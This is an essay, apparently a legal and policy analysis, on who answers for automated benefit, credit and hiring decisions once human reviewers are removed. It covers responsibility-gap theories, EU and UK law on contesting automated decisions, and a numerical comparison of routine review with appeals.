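Under Britain's self-driving law, a company must answer for how each authorised car drives. If a benefits agency stops reviewing its software's decisions, no company has to answer for them in this way unless a legislature requires it. A claimant whose payments stop can no longer ask to speak to the person who approved the decision. A court has no decision-maker to question, and voters do not know which official to hold responsible. The agency can blame the software, the developer can blame the settings the agency chose, and both can blame whoever supplied the data.

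Even a caseworker who misses most errors helps establish who is responsible for a decision, because they can say what was in the file, admit a mistake and name the manager who set the workload. Without such a reviewer, there may be an accountability gap, in which a decision does harm and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

### Why nobody may be responsible

Philosophers usually call this a responsibility gap. The idea comes from Matthias (2004), who argues in *The responsibility gap* that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this rule because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as described; otherwise, the manufacturer does.

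A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator ordered it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

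In a footnote, he dismisses the idea of adding a human checker, using the example of software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He writes that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. This argument is too hasty for a hospital that wants both the expert and the machine, but it applies to an agency that bought software because it could not afford enough caseworkers.

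Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias described only part of the problem. Large bureaucracies and companies spread decisions over so many people that blame was hard to assign long before machines could learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish four kinds of responsibility, any one of which can be missing while the others remain.

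| Gap | What is missing | After a wrongly stopped benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | The caseworker cannot tell the claimant why the payment stopped |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A private contractor made the important choices, and the legislature cannot question it |
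| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to carry it out | Nobody thought it was their job to check the latest update |

Philosophers disagree about how real these responsibility gaps are. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists Tigard and Königs among those who deny that there is a gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Better records would solve the problem for a claimant who cannot find out who is responsible for a decision, but not for one facing a decision for which nobody is responsible.

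### Reviewers who could not have known

Under Matthias's own test, responsibility requires knowledge and control. This excuses many reviewers, because a caseworker who cannot tell a wrong output from a right one is not responsible for approving it. Crootof and colleagues similarly write that a person in the loop may legitimately answer for a decision if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame without having these, a concept similar to the moral crumple zone.

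Tschider calls such people "liability shields". A contract that shifts liability to them can rely on a list of duties in a manual. Tesla's manual tells drivers to keep the cameras clean, keep their hands on the wheel and always watch the road, so after a crash the company can point to the duty the driver neglected. Tschider adds that it is inaccurate to say "nobody" is liable when this defence succeeds, because the victim bears the cost.

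Public agencies can also use reviewers to "shirk accountability", as Green puts it in a phrase that Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote in *Humanwashing*. They use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a human in the loop without disclosing what that person achieves.

Blaming the nearest person can also delay the discovery of what went wrong. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, blame fell first on the pilots, who could not have explained the underlying problems even if they had survived. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Regulators found that Boeing had misled them about the system, which left pilots' training materials without adequate information. Boeing had also considered and rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots when the system failed to activate.

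Removing a reviewer who would be wrongly blamed does not establish who is responsible, however. Companies have other ways to deflect blame, and *No One to Blame* (2026) lists disclaimers, terms of service and design choices among them. All four gaps may be just as wide without the reviewer.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that giving the reviewer a larger part in the decision involves a trade-off. If a person only approves the final output, that person's contribution is clear, but how the system reached the output may not be. If the person and the system exchange questions and answers throughout, an investigator can follow more of the steps but will struggle to say whose contribution caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British asbestos cases, in which workers fell ill after several employers had exposed them and nobody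 could establish which exposure was the cause. In a 2006 case, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

### The people who chose the system

Matthias's argument concerns single outcomes that nobody could predict. Suppose an official approves a system for 50,000 decisions a year after tests show an error rate of 2%. She cannot know which claimants it will wrong, but she knows there will be about a thousand a year. She can answer for accepting that number, for the alternatives she rejected and for what the agency will do for those people. Matthias allows that the manufacturer of the lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

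If somebody made a bad choice earlier, for instance by ignoring a test result, that person can be blamed for the decision that no one reviewed. If everyone took proper care, there may be nobody to blame, and the law should not blame someone anyway. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. A benefits agency could also make an error that is nobody's fault, but it would still owe the claimants an explanation and their money.

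It is harder to get an explanation than to assign blame. The official can say why she approved the system, but perhaps not why it stopped one woman's payments, so the moral accountability gap may remain. It is also not enough for the agency alone to answer to the public. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers software that advances some of its designer's own priorities. The paper argues that if the public can question the agency but not the developer, the agency is accountable only in form.

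Strict liability does little to provide either kind of explanation. It compensates the victim, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count as one of the purposes of blame, and gives the provider a financial reason to prevent harm, which helps with active responsibility. But a claimant who receives a cheque may never learn why her payments stopped. A court that does not have to decide whether anyone was careless may also learn less about who was, and a confidential settlement reveals nothing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "legal solutionism" to revise liability rules without saying how moral and social practices should change.

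The philosopher John Danaher, by contrast, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and whoever makes them carries a heavy burden. Machines could relieve people of that burden, if we accept that nobody is then to blame for the result. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) make the related point that people may prefer lotteries for some high-stakes decisions because they want no human judging who deserves to win.

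This argument could justify letting a machine choose between equally needy applicants. At most it excuses blaming no one for the outcome, since an official would still have to explain why the agency held a lottery and show that it was fair. It does not apply when an agency wrongly stops a benefit, because that decision had a right answer.

Nyholm, Lang and a colleague propose that the people involved with black-box AI in medicine voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. A conscientious hospital might do this, but the worst agencies probably would not, so a legislature would have to assign the responsibility to a particular job.

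### Other reasons to have a person there

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer's job is to correct the system. Crootof and colleagues list eight other roles. A person in the loop can:

- take over or stop the system in an emergency
- give reasons for the decision
- protect the dignity of the person it affects
- take responsibility
- slow the process down
- help people use the system
- keep a job that would otherwise disappear
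- serve as a sign that somebody has done something about the risk

A low catch rate is evidence that the reviewer is bad at correcting errors, but it is little evidence about the reviewer's other roles. It can also be a misleading measure of correction. Suppose software recommends an operation, assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, and the doctor overrides it because this patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds. A test that treated the software's usual answer as correct would count the override as an error.

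Friction, the role of slowing decisions down, is a weak reason to keep a human reviewer, because a daily limit on decisions would have the same effect. Michigan reversed 44,000 unemployment-fraud cases and refunded $21 million after the MIDAS affair, according to an Associated Press report that Crootof and colleagues cite. If an employee had needed to spend ten minutes on each case before the agency could act, the work would have taken about 7,300 hours, or roughly a year for four people. Even if those four people never noticed an error, complaints about the first accusations would have arrived before the agency had made most of the others.

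Dignity is a better reason. On one view, an important decision about a person is more humane because another human being made it. Evidence about how many errors reviewers catch cannot refute this belief, but a legislature that acts on it should be open about any extra errors that result. In the first section's example of a strong system, the reviewer raised the number of errors from 100 to 105 in every 1,000 cases. Human review may be worth those five extra mistakes, but the five people affected deserve to know that the legislature thought so. On a more modest view, dignity requires somebody to listen to the claimant and take her circumstances into account, which is a pretence unless that person can affect the result.

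An employee can give reasons for a decision without having the power to change it, as Crootof and colleagues point out, but needs some insight into how the system reached it. Otherwise the employee is making up an explanation afterwards. People also seem to care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate as AI's role in them grew, although the source of the data affected their views far more.

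In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling proposes a stricter standard for American officials who write regulations. She argues that when the law requires them to give reasons, they may not have a machine write the draft and then edit it, because writing is how people discover that an argument does not work. Her argument concerns rules that apply to the whole public. An agency could hardly have people write thousands of benefits letters a week, but it could require a person to write the reasons in the few cases that depend on judgment.

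### When the person is only for show

A reviewer without influence can do harm. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns away a driver because her insurance card is digital and the rules require paper. The driver sees a human face and assumes a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare such clerks to the shutter sound on a phone camera, which imitates a mechanical shutter the phone does not have.

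The driver wastes her effort on someone who cannot help. The arrangement also misleads the public, since people who believe that officials still make these decisions have no reason to ask whether they want machines to make them. In the reverse arrangement, hidden workers run a process that looks automatic, and people complain about the software when the fault may lie with the workers or their instructions.

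The appearance of human involvement is sometimes harmless or even kind. Many people think that a person should tell a patient they are dying, even if a machine made the prediction. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept this because the messenger does not pretend to have made the prediction. A benefits agency could follow the same rule by having a caseworker tell the claimant at the start that software made the decision, explain the grounds, and pass any objection to someone with the power to act on it. A signature suggesting that the caseworker had weighed the evidence would break the rule.

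### How one benefits agency could do it

Suppose an agency may let software stop unemployment payments for suspected fraud without human review. In a normal week, the software stops 400 people's payments and is wrong about eight of them. Then the developer releases an update that causes the software to misread three months' wages as one month's, and it wrongly stops another 200 people's payments every week.

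The legislature has made the agency appoint a responsible official, who does not review individual cases. Her name is on every letter, and she signed the original approval, which lists the test results and the number of errors she expected. Connecticut has a modest precedent, requiring companies that use "electronic self-help", such as disabling a customer's device remotely, to publish the name and phone number of a person who can deal with complaints.

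For each decision, the agency has to log the software version, the data used, the rule or score that stopped the payment, and who last changed the settings. Once staff find one misread wage record, they can use the log to find everyone else affected, including people who never complained. They can also tell each claimant in a sentence what happened. The agency's contract requires the developer to hand over its own test records and to answer the same public inquiry as the agency.

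The official also needs a way to discover the fault. Every week, auditors choose 20 of the stopped cases at random and decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the software's reasons. Normally they find an error in fewer than half of the weeks. After the update, 208 of the 600 weekly decisions are wrong, so the auditors should find about seven errors in their sample. If the rule is to suspend the software when they find three, the official has about a 99% chance of stopping it after the first bad week, and fewer than one normal week in a hundred will trigger a false alarm. If the auditors only reviewed the software's output and caught 34% of its errors, as the dermatologists did with CORA, the chance of stopping it that soon would fall to about 42%.

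She must be able to suspend the software that day, without permission from the department that counts on the savings. Claimants then keep their payments while staff investigate. Stopping after one week instead of four would spare 600 people. She must also send an outside inspector an incident report covering what failed, how many people it harmed and what the developer knew. The EU's AI Act places overlapping duties on the organisation that deploys the software, not on one official.

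Who is to blame depends on what the inquiry finds. The developer's managers may be to blame if they skipped their usual tests, or the official may be if she ignored the auditors. If everybody did their job properly, nobody may be to blame. The official would still have to explain the failure in public and see that the agency repaid the money.

An official whose name is on hundreds of letters a week could easily become a liability sponge herself, taking the blame for errors she had no power to prevent. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she has a budget for the audits, access to the developer's engineers and the right to refuse a purchase. A minister who tells her to restart the software should have to do so in writing and answer for what follows. *No One to Blame* describes how accountability decays as developers hand over their work, models drift and users change their habits, so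 each new official should see current test results and sign a new approval rather than inherit the old one.

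## Can people still contest a decision made without a reviewer?

A common objection to dropping the reviewer is that people would lose contestability, the practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. An official who is accountable for 50,000 decisions a year is little help to someone who wants one of them changed.

The law can drop the reviewer and still require somebody to answer when a person challenges a decision about them. A reviewer checks the decision before it takes effect, usually without hearing from that person, and the challenge comes afterwards. In some cases, European law already gives people more rights to challenge a decision if nobody reviewed it.

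### What Article 22(3) guarantees

Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets out what an organisation owes people when a contract or their consent allows it to make a solely automated decision. At a minimum, they must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law must include at least the same three safeguards, according to the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). (The CJEU is the EU's Court of Justice.)

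The right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) is weak. The article sets no deadline and doesn't say what makes a challenge succeed, and the human who intervenes works for the organisation that made the decision.

It also covers only decisions that count as solely automated, so a company could use a token reviewer to avoid giving people these rights. SCHUFA used a similar defence, saying that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

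The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

The ruling depends on how closely lenders follow the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A lender whose staff often depart from the score might therefore fall outside the ruling, even if they depart from it in the wrong cases. The Joint Research Centre found that an AI's bias can affect even staff who often reject its advice, so this lender's applicants could get a biased decision and have no rights under Article 22(3).

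A better rule would give people a right to challenge any decision with serious consequences, whether a person or a machine made it. Public bodies often have to offer something similar already. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that other laws still require human review and transparency for many decisions outside Article 22.

### An explanation that people can use

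A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to contest. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her case said the information she received suggested her credit was good.

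In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to automated decisions have a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. The explanation has to show which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because few people could understand either. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation.

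A company can't withhold information from a customer just by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

Suppose the firm tells CK she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. If she has lived there for six years and the firm recorded only one, she has found the mistake. Unlike the doctors misled by explanations, she knows the facts of her case. The explanation is less useful if the records are right and she thinks the rule is unfair. She knows what to challenge, but Article 22(3) doesn't determine whether she should win.

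The case also shows how slow contesting a decision can be, and few people would spend more than five years on a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the firm had already told her enough, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025.

### Britain drops the prohibition and keeps the challenge

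The UK has largely replaced its limits on fully automated decisions with a right to challenge them. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, lets organisations make most decisions that significantly affect people with no human involved. Tighter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

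The law can allow a decision to be made without a human reviewer and still require a human to review it if someone contests it. But Britain did not require organisations to prove that their systems work before removing the reviewer, and the new rules do not add strict liability or a requirement for approval before use.

The right to challenge also depends on people knowing they have it. A rejected candidate who thinks a manager read her application has no reason to ask for a human to review it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*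 reports that many also failed to explain clearly to candidates how they used automation. The sample is small, and the interviews ended just before the new rules were fully in force.

The safeguards apply only if a decision had "no meaningful human involvement", and the Act lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not meet that description. If regulations treated a quick glance at a score as meaningful, people would lose all four safeguards. If tests show that a reviewer approves nearly everything, the law should count that as evidence that the review is not meaningful, treat the decision as automated, and let people challenge it.

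An unusual exception in the Act lets the police withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This keeps a human check but removes the affected person's chance to correct the facts, which is what would most likely make the check useful.

The EU may also loosen its rules. Besides weakening Article 22's prohibition, the Commission's proposal would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The final wording is still open. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

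### Moving the person to the appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets online platforms use software to remove posts without human review, but if a user complains, Article 20 requires "appropriately qualified staff" to be involved, as Schwemer and Koivisto explain in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). They doubt whether this is enough to correct errors or undo the harm of a wrongful removal. If a platform restores a candidate's post the day after an election, the post can no longer influence the vote.

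Article 20 requires staff to supervise the handling of complaints and bars platforms from deciding them "solely" by automated means. A moderator who approves whatever a second program recommends might meet this requirement, so moving human review to the appeal could reproduce the problem of token review.

A human reviewer should do better on appeal than in routine review, partly because the affected person can supply facts that the system never had. A caseworker who sees only a low reported income may have no reason to doubt it, but a claimant can produce the missing payslip. Appeals are also fewer, so each can get more time. And the reviewer has to give reasons to someone who will read them and may object.

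In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that human review cannot keep up with automated decisions. Appeals partly avoid this problem because most people never file one. His other complaint, that companies give reviewers strict instructions and no real power, applies equally to appeals.

Another advantage of appeals is that people who know a refusal is a mistake may be more likely to file them, which would raise the share of wrong decisions under review. As shown earlier, a reviewer reduces errors only if that share is high enough.

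Suppose a system refuses 100,000 people, 10,000 of them wrongly. The reviewer is as good as the dermatologists who checked CORA, correcting 34% of wrong refusals and reversing about 10% of right ones. The table compares reviewing every refusal with reviewing only those that people appeal, in two cases. In both cases, 5% of wrongly refused people appeal. The share of rightly refused people who appeal is 1% in the first case and 5% in the second.

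| | Reviewer checks every refusal | Rightly refused people seldom appeal | Both groups appeal equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reviewed | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Right refusals reviewed | 90,000 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 3,400 | 170 | 170 |
| Right refusals changed | 9,000 | 90 | 450 |
| Effect on total errors | 5,600 more | 80 fewer | 280 more |

A mediocre reviewer who does harm when checking every decision does some good when hearing only appeals, provided that the appeals come from people who received wrong decisions. But people may appeal against correct decisions instead. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved. If the reviewers give in, the total number of errors rises.

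Direct evidence on appeals is scarce, since the experiments described earlier tested people who checked outputs without hearing from anyone affected. Those experiments do support the argument about new facts, since the child-welfare workers did well with their own records to consult. Extra time alone looks less promising, because flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even when they had twelve minutes per case. Having to answer the claimant may make reviewers more careful, but this is untested. Researchers could test it by planting cases with known answers among ordinary appeals.

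### How few errors appeals reach

Even a good appeal reviewer can correct only the mistakes that people bring. If 10,000 people receive wrongful refusals, 5% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the number corrected is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 300.

The other 9,700 wrong refusals stand. Even if every appeal succeeded, only 500 would be corrected, because 9,500 people never appealed. A reviewer who caught 30% of the errors before the letters went out would have corrected 3,000, but would also have wrongly approved some people. For appeals to correct as many at the original 60% success rate, half of the wrongly refused people would have to appeal. Appeals are therefore no substitute for fixing a poor system.

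American health insurance shows a similar pattern. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF (2025), covers requests for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans. Insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 306,000 denials, fewer than one in ten.

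These figures cover decisions by people as well as software, so they don't measure AI errors. The high success rate also doesn't mean that most denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some won by sending in a missing document. But if even a quarter of the 2.8 million unchallenged denials were mistakes, those mistakes would outnumber the reversals by more than two to one.

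Simpler forms and free advice would bring in more appeals, but it would help more to use successful appeals to find other people affected by the same fault. Suppose that half of the 10,000 wrongful refusals came from one fault, such as software that misreads a type of payslip. If the agency handles appeals one at a time, it corrects 300 cases. If it must find and reopen every case with the same fault after the first few successful appeals, it corrects all 5,000 of those and another 150 through ordinary appeals. To do this, the agency would need the logs described earlier and someone to look for patterns in the appeals.

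### Huq's right to a good machine

Huq would go further in shifting attention from the single case to the system. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four reasons for a general right to have a human decide:

- Humans might be more accurate across the whole population.
- The person affected may want to take part and offer reasons.
- A machine may fail to give reasons or treat people as individuals.
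- Machine decisions may harm society more widely.

He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He also argues that people already shape machine decisions, for instance by designing the system, so the dispute is about when a human takes part.

In place of that right, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq wants his right to address due process, privacy and discrimination as well. It would apply where governments make many similar decisions and have enough past data to predict well, as in welfare or bail, but not to many of the questions that trials now settle. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with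 humans".

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and, under pressure from residents, let people choose where to dig. They found defective pipes far less often than the program had. A right to a human decision would have protected this less effective method.

Another of Huq's examples is harder to reconcile with his proposal. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into it. A system can be well calibrated over thousands of applicants and still be wrong about her. A court that examined its overall accuracy might find nothing to correct, so Taylor needed someone to look at her file.

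Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted and leave out qualitative information, which changes the nature of the decision. They also accept that people often review algorithmic output badly. An appeal addresses both problems better than routine review does, because the claimant can describe what the data left out and the reviewer has something besides the output to consider.

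Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that American law needs an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. Kaminski also co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*. Their paper distinguishes precise procedures from broad standards, and rights that only guarantee a process from rights that also say what outcome a person is entitled to. The second distinction affects who can win a challenge. A claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, so she can prove that a refusal was wrong. A rejected job applicant usually has no right to the job, so she can get a hearing and still lose, unless the law names grounds on which she should win, such as false data or discrimination.

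The right Huq proposes and the one Kaminski and Urban propose would catch different mistakes. Most claimants could never discover that a system is less accurate for people from their region, because each sees only one decision. An auditor who studies the results for all claimants could find that pattern, but might never learn that the agency has confused one claimant with her sister.

### Contesting decisions under each replacement

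A ban gives people back a human decision-maker, who can listen and explain. But Article 22 no longer covers them, so their right to appeal has to come from other law, usually the ordinary law on public decisions. A rejected job applicant may have no such law to rely on. If officials secretly keep using the banned software, decisions become even harder to contest, because the claimant will argue against the reasons in the letter without knowing that the real reason was a score.

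The best time to secure a way for people to contest decisions is before a system is approved for use. The regulator can withhold approval until the deployer shows that it gives usable explanations and has enough appeal staff with the power to change results. It can also require the deployer to continue payments during an appeal and to publish how many people appeal and how many win. But agencies may cite the approval to defend their decisions against people who appeal. Even if the regulator has accepted a 2% error rate, a claimant must still be able to show that the decision in her case was one of the errors.

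Strict liability on the provider does the least for someone who wants a decision changed. A court can order the provider to pay her, but the deployer controls the benefit or loan and may not be a party to the case. Under the EU's product-liability rules, a wrongly refused loan doesn't even count as damage.

A legislature could add a fixed payment of €500 for each wrongful refusal, but requiring a successful appeal as proof would weaken it. For 10,000 wrongful refusals, the provider should owe €5 million. If only people who win an appeal are paid, and 300 win, it owes €150,000, and every obstacle to appealing saves it money. The provider might then press its customers to make the appeal form longer. The legislature could remove that incentive by charging the provider according to the error rate that independent auditors find in a random sample. People who appealed could still get their own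 decisions changed.
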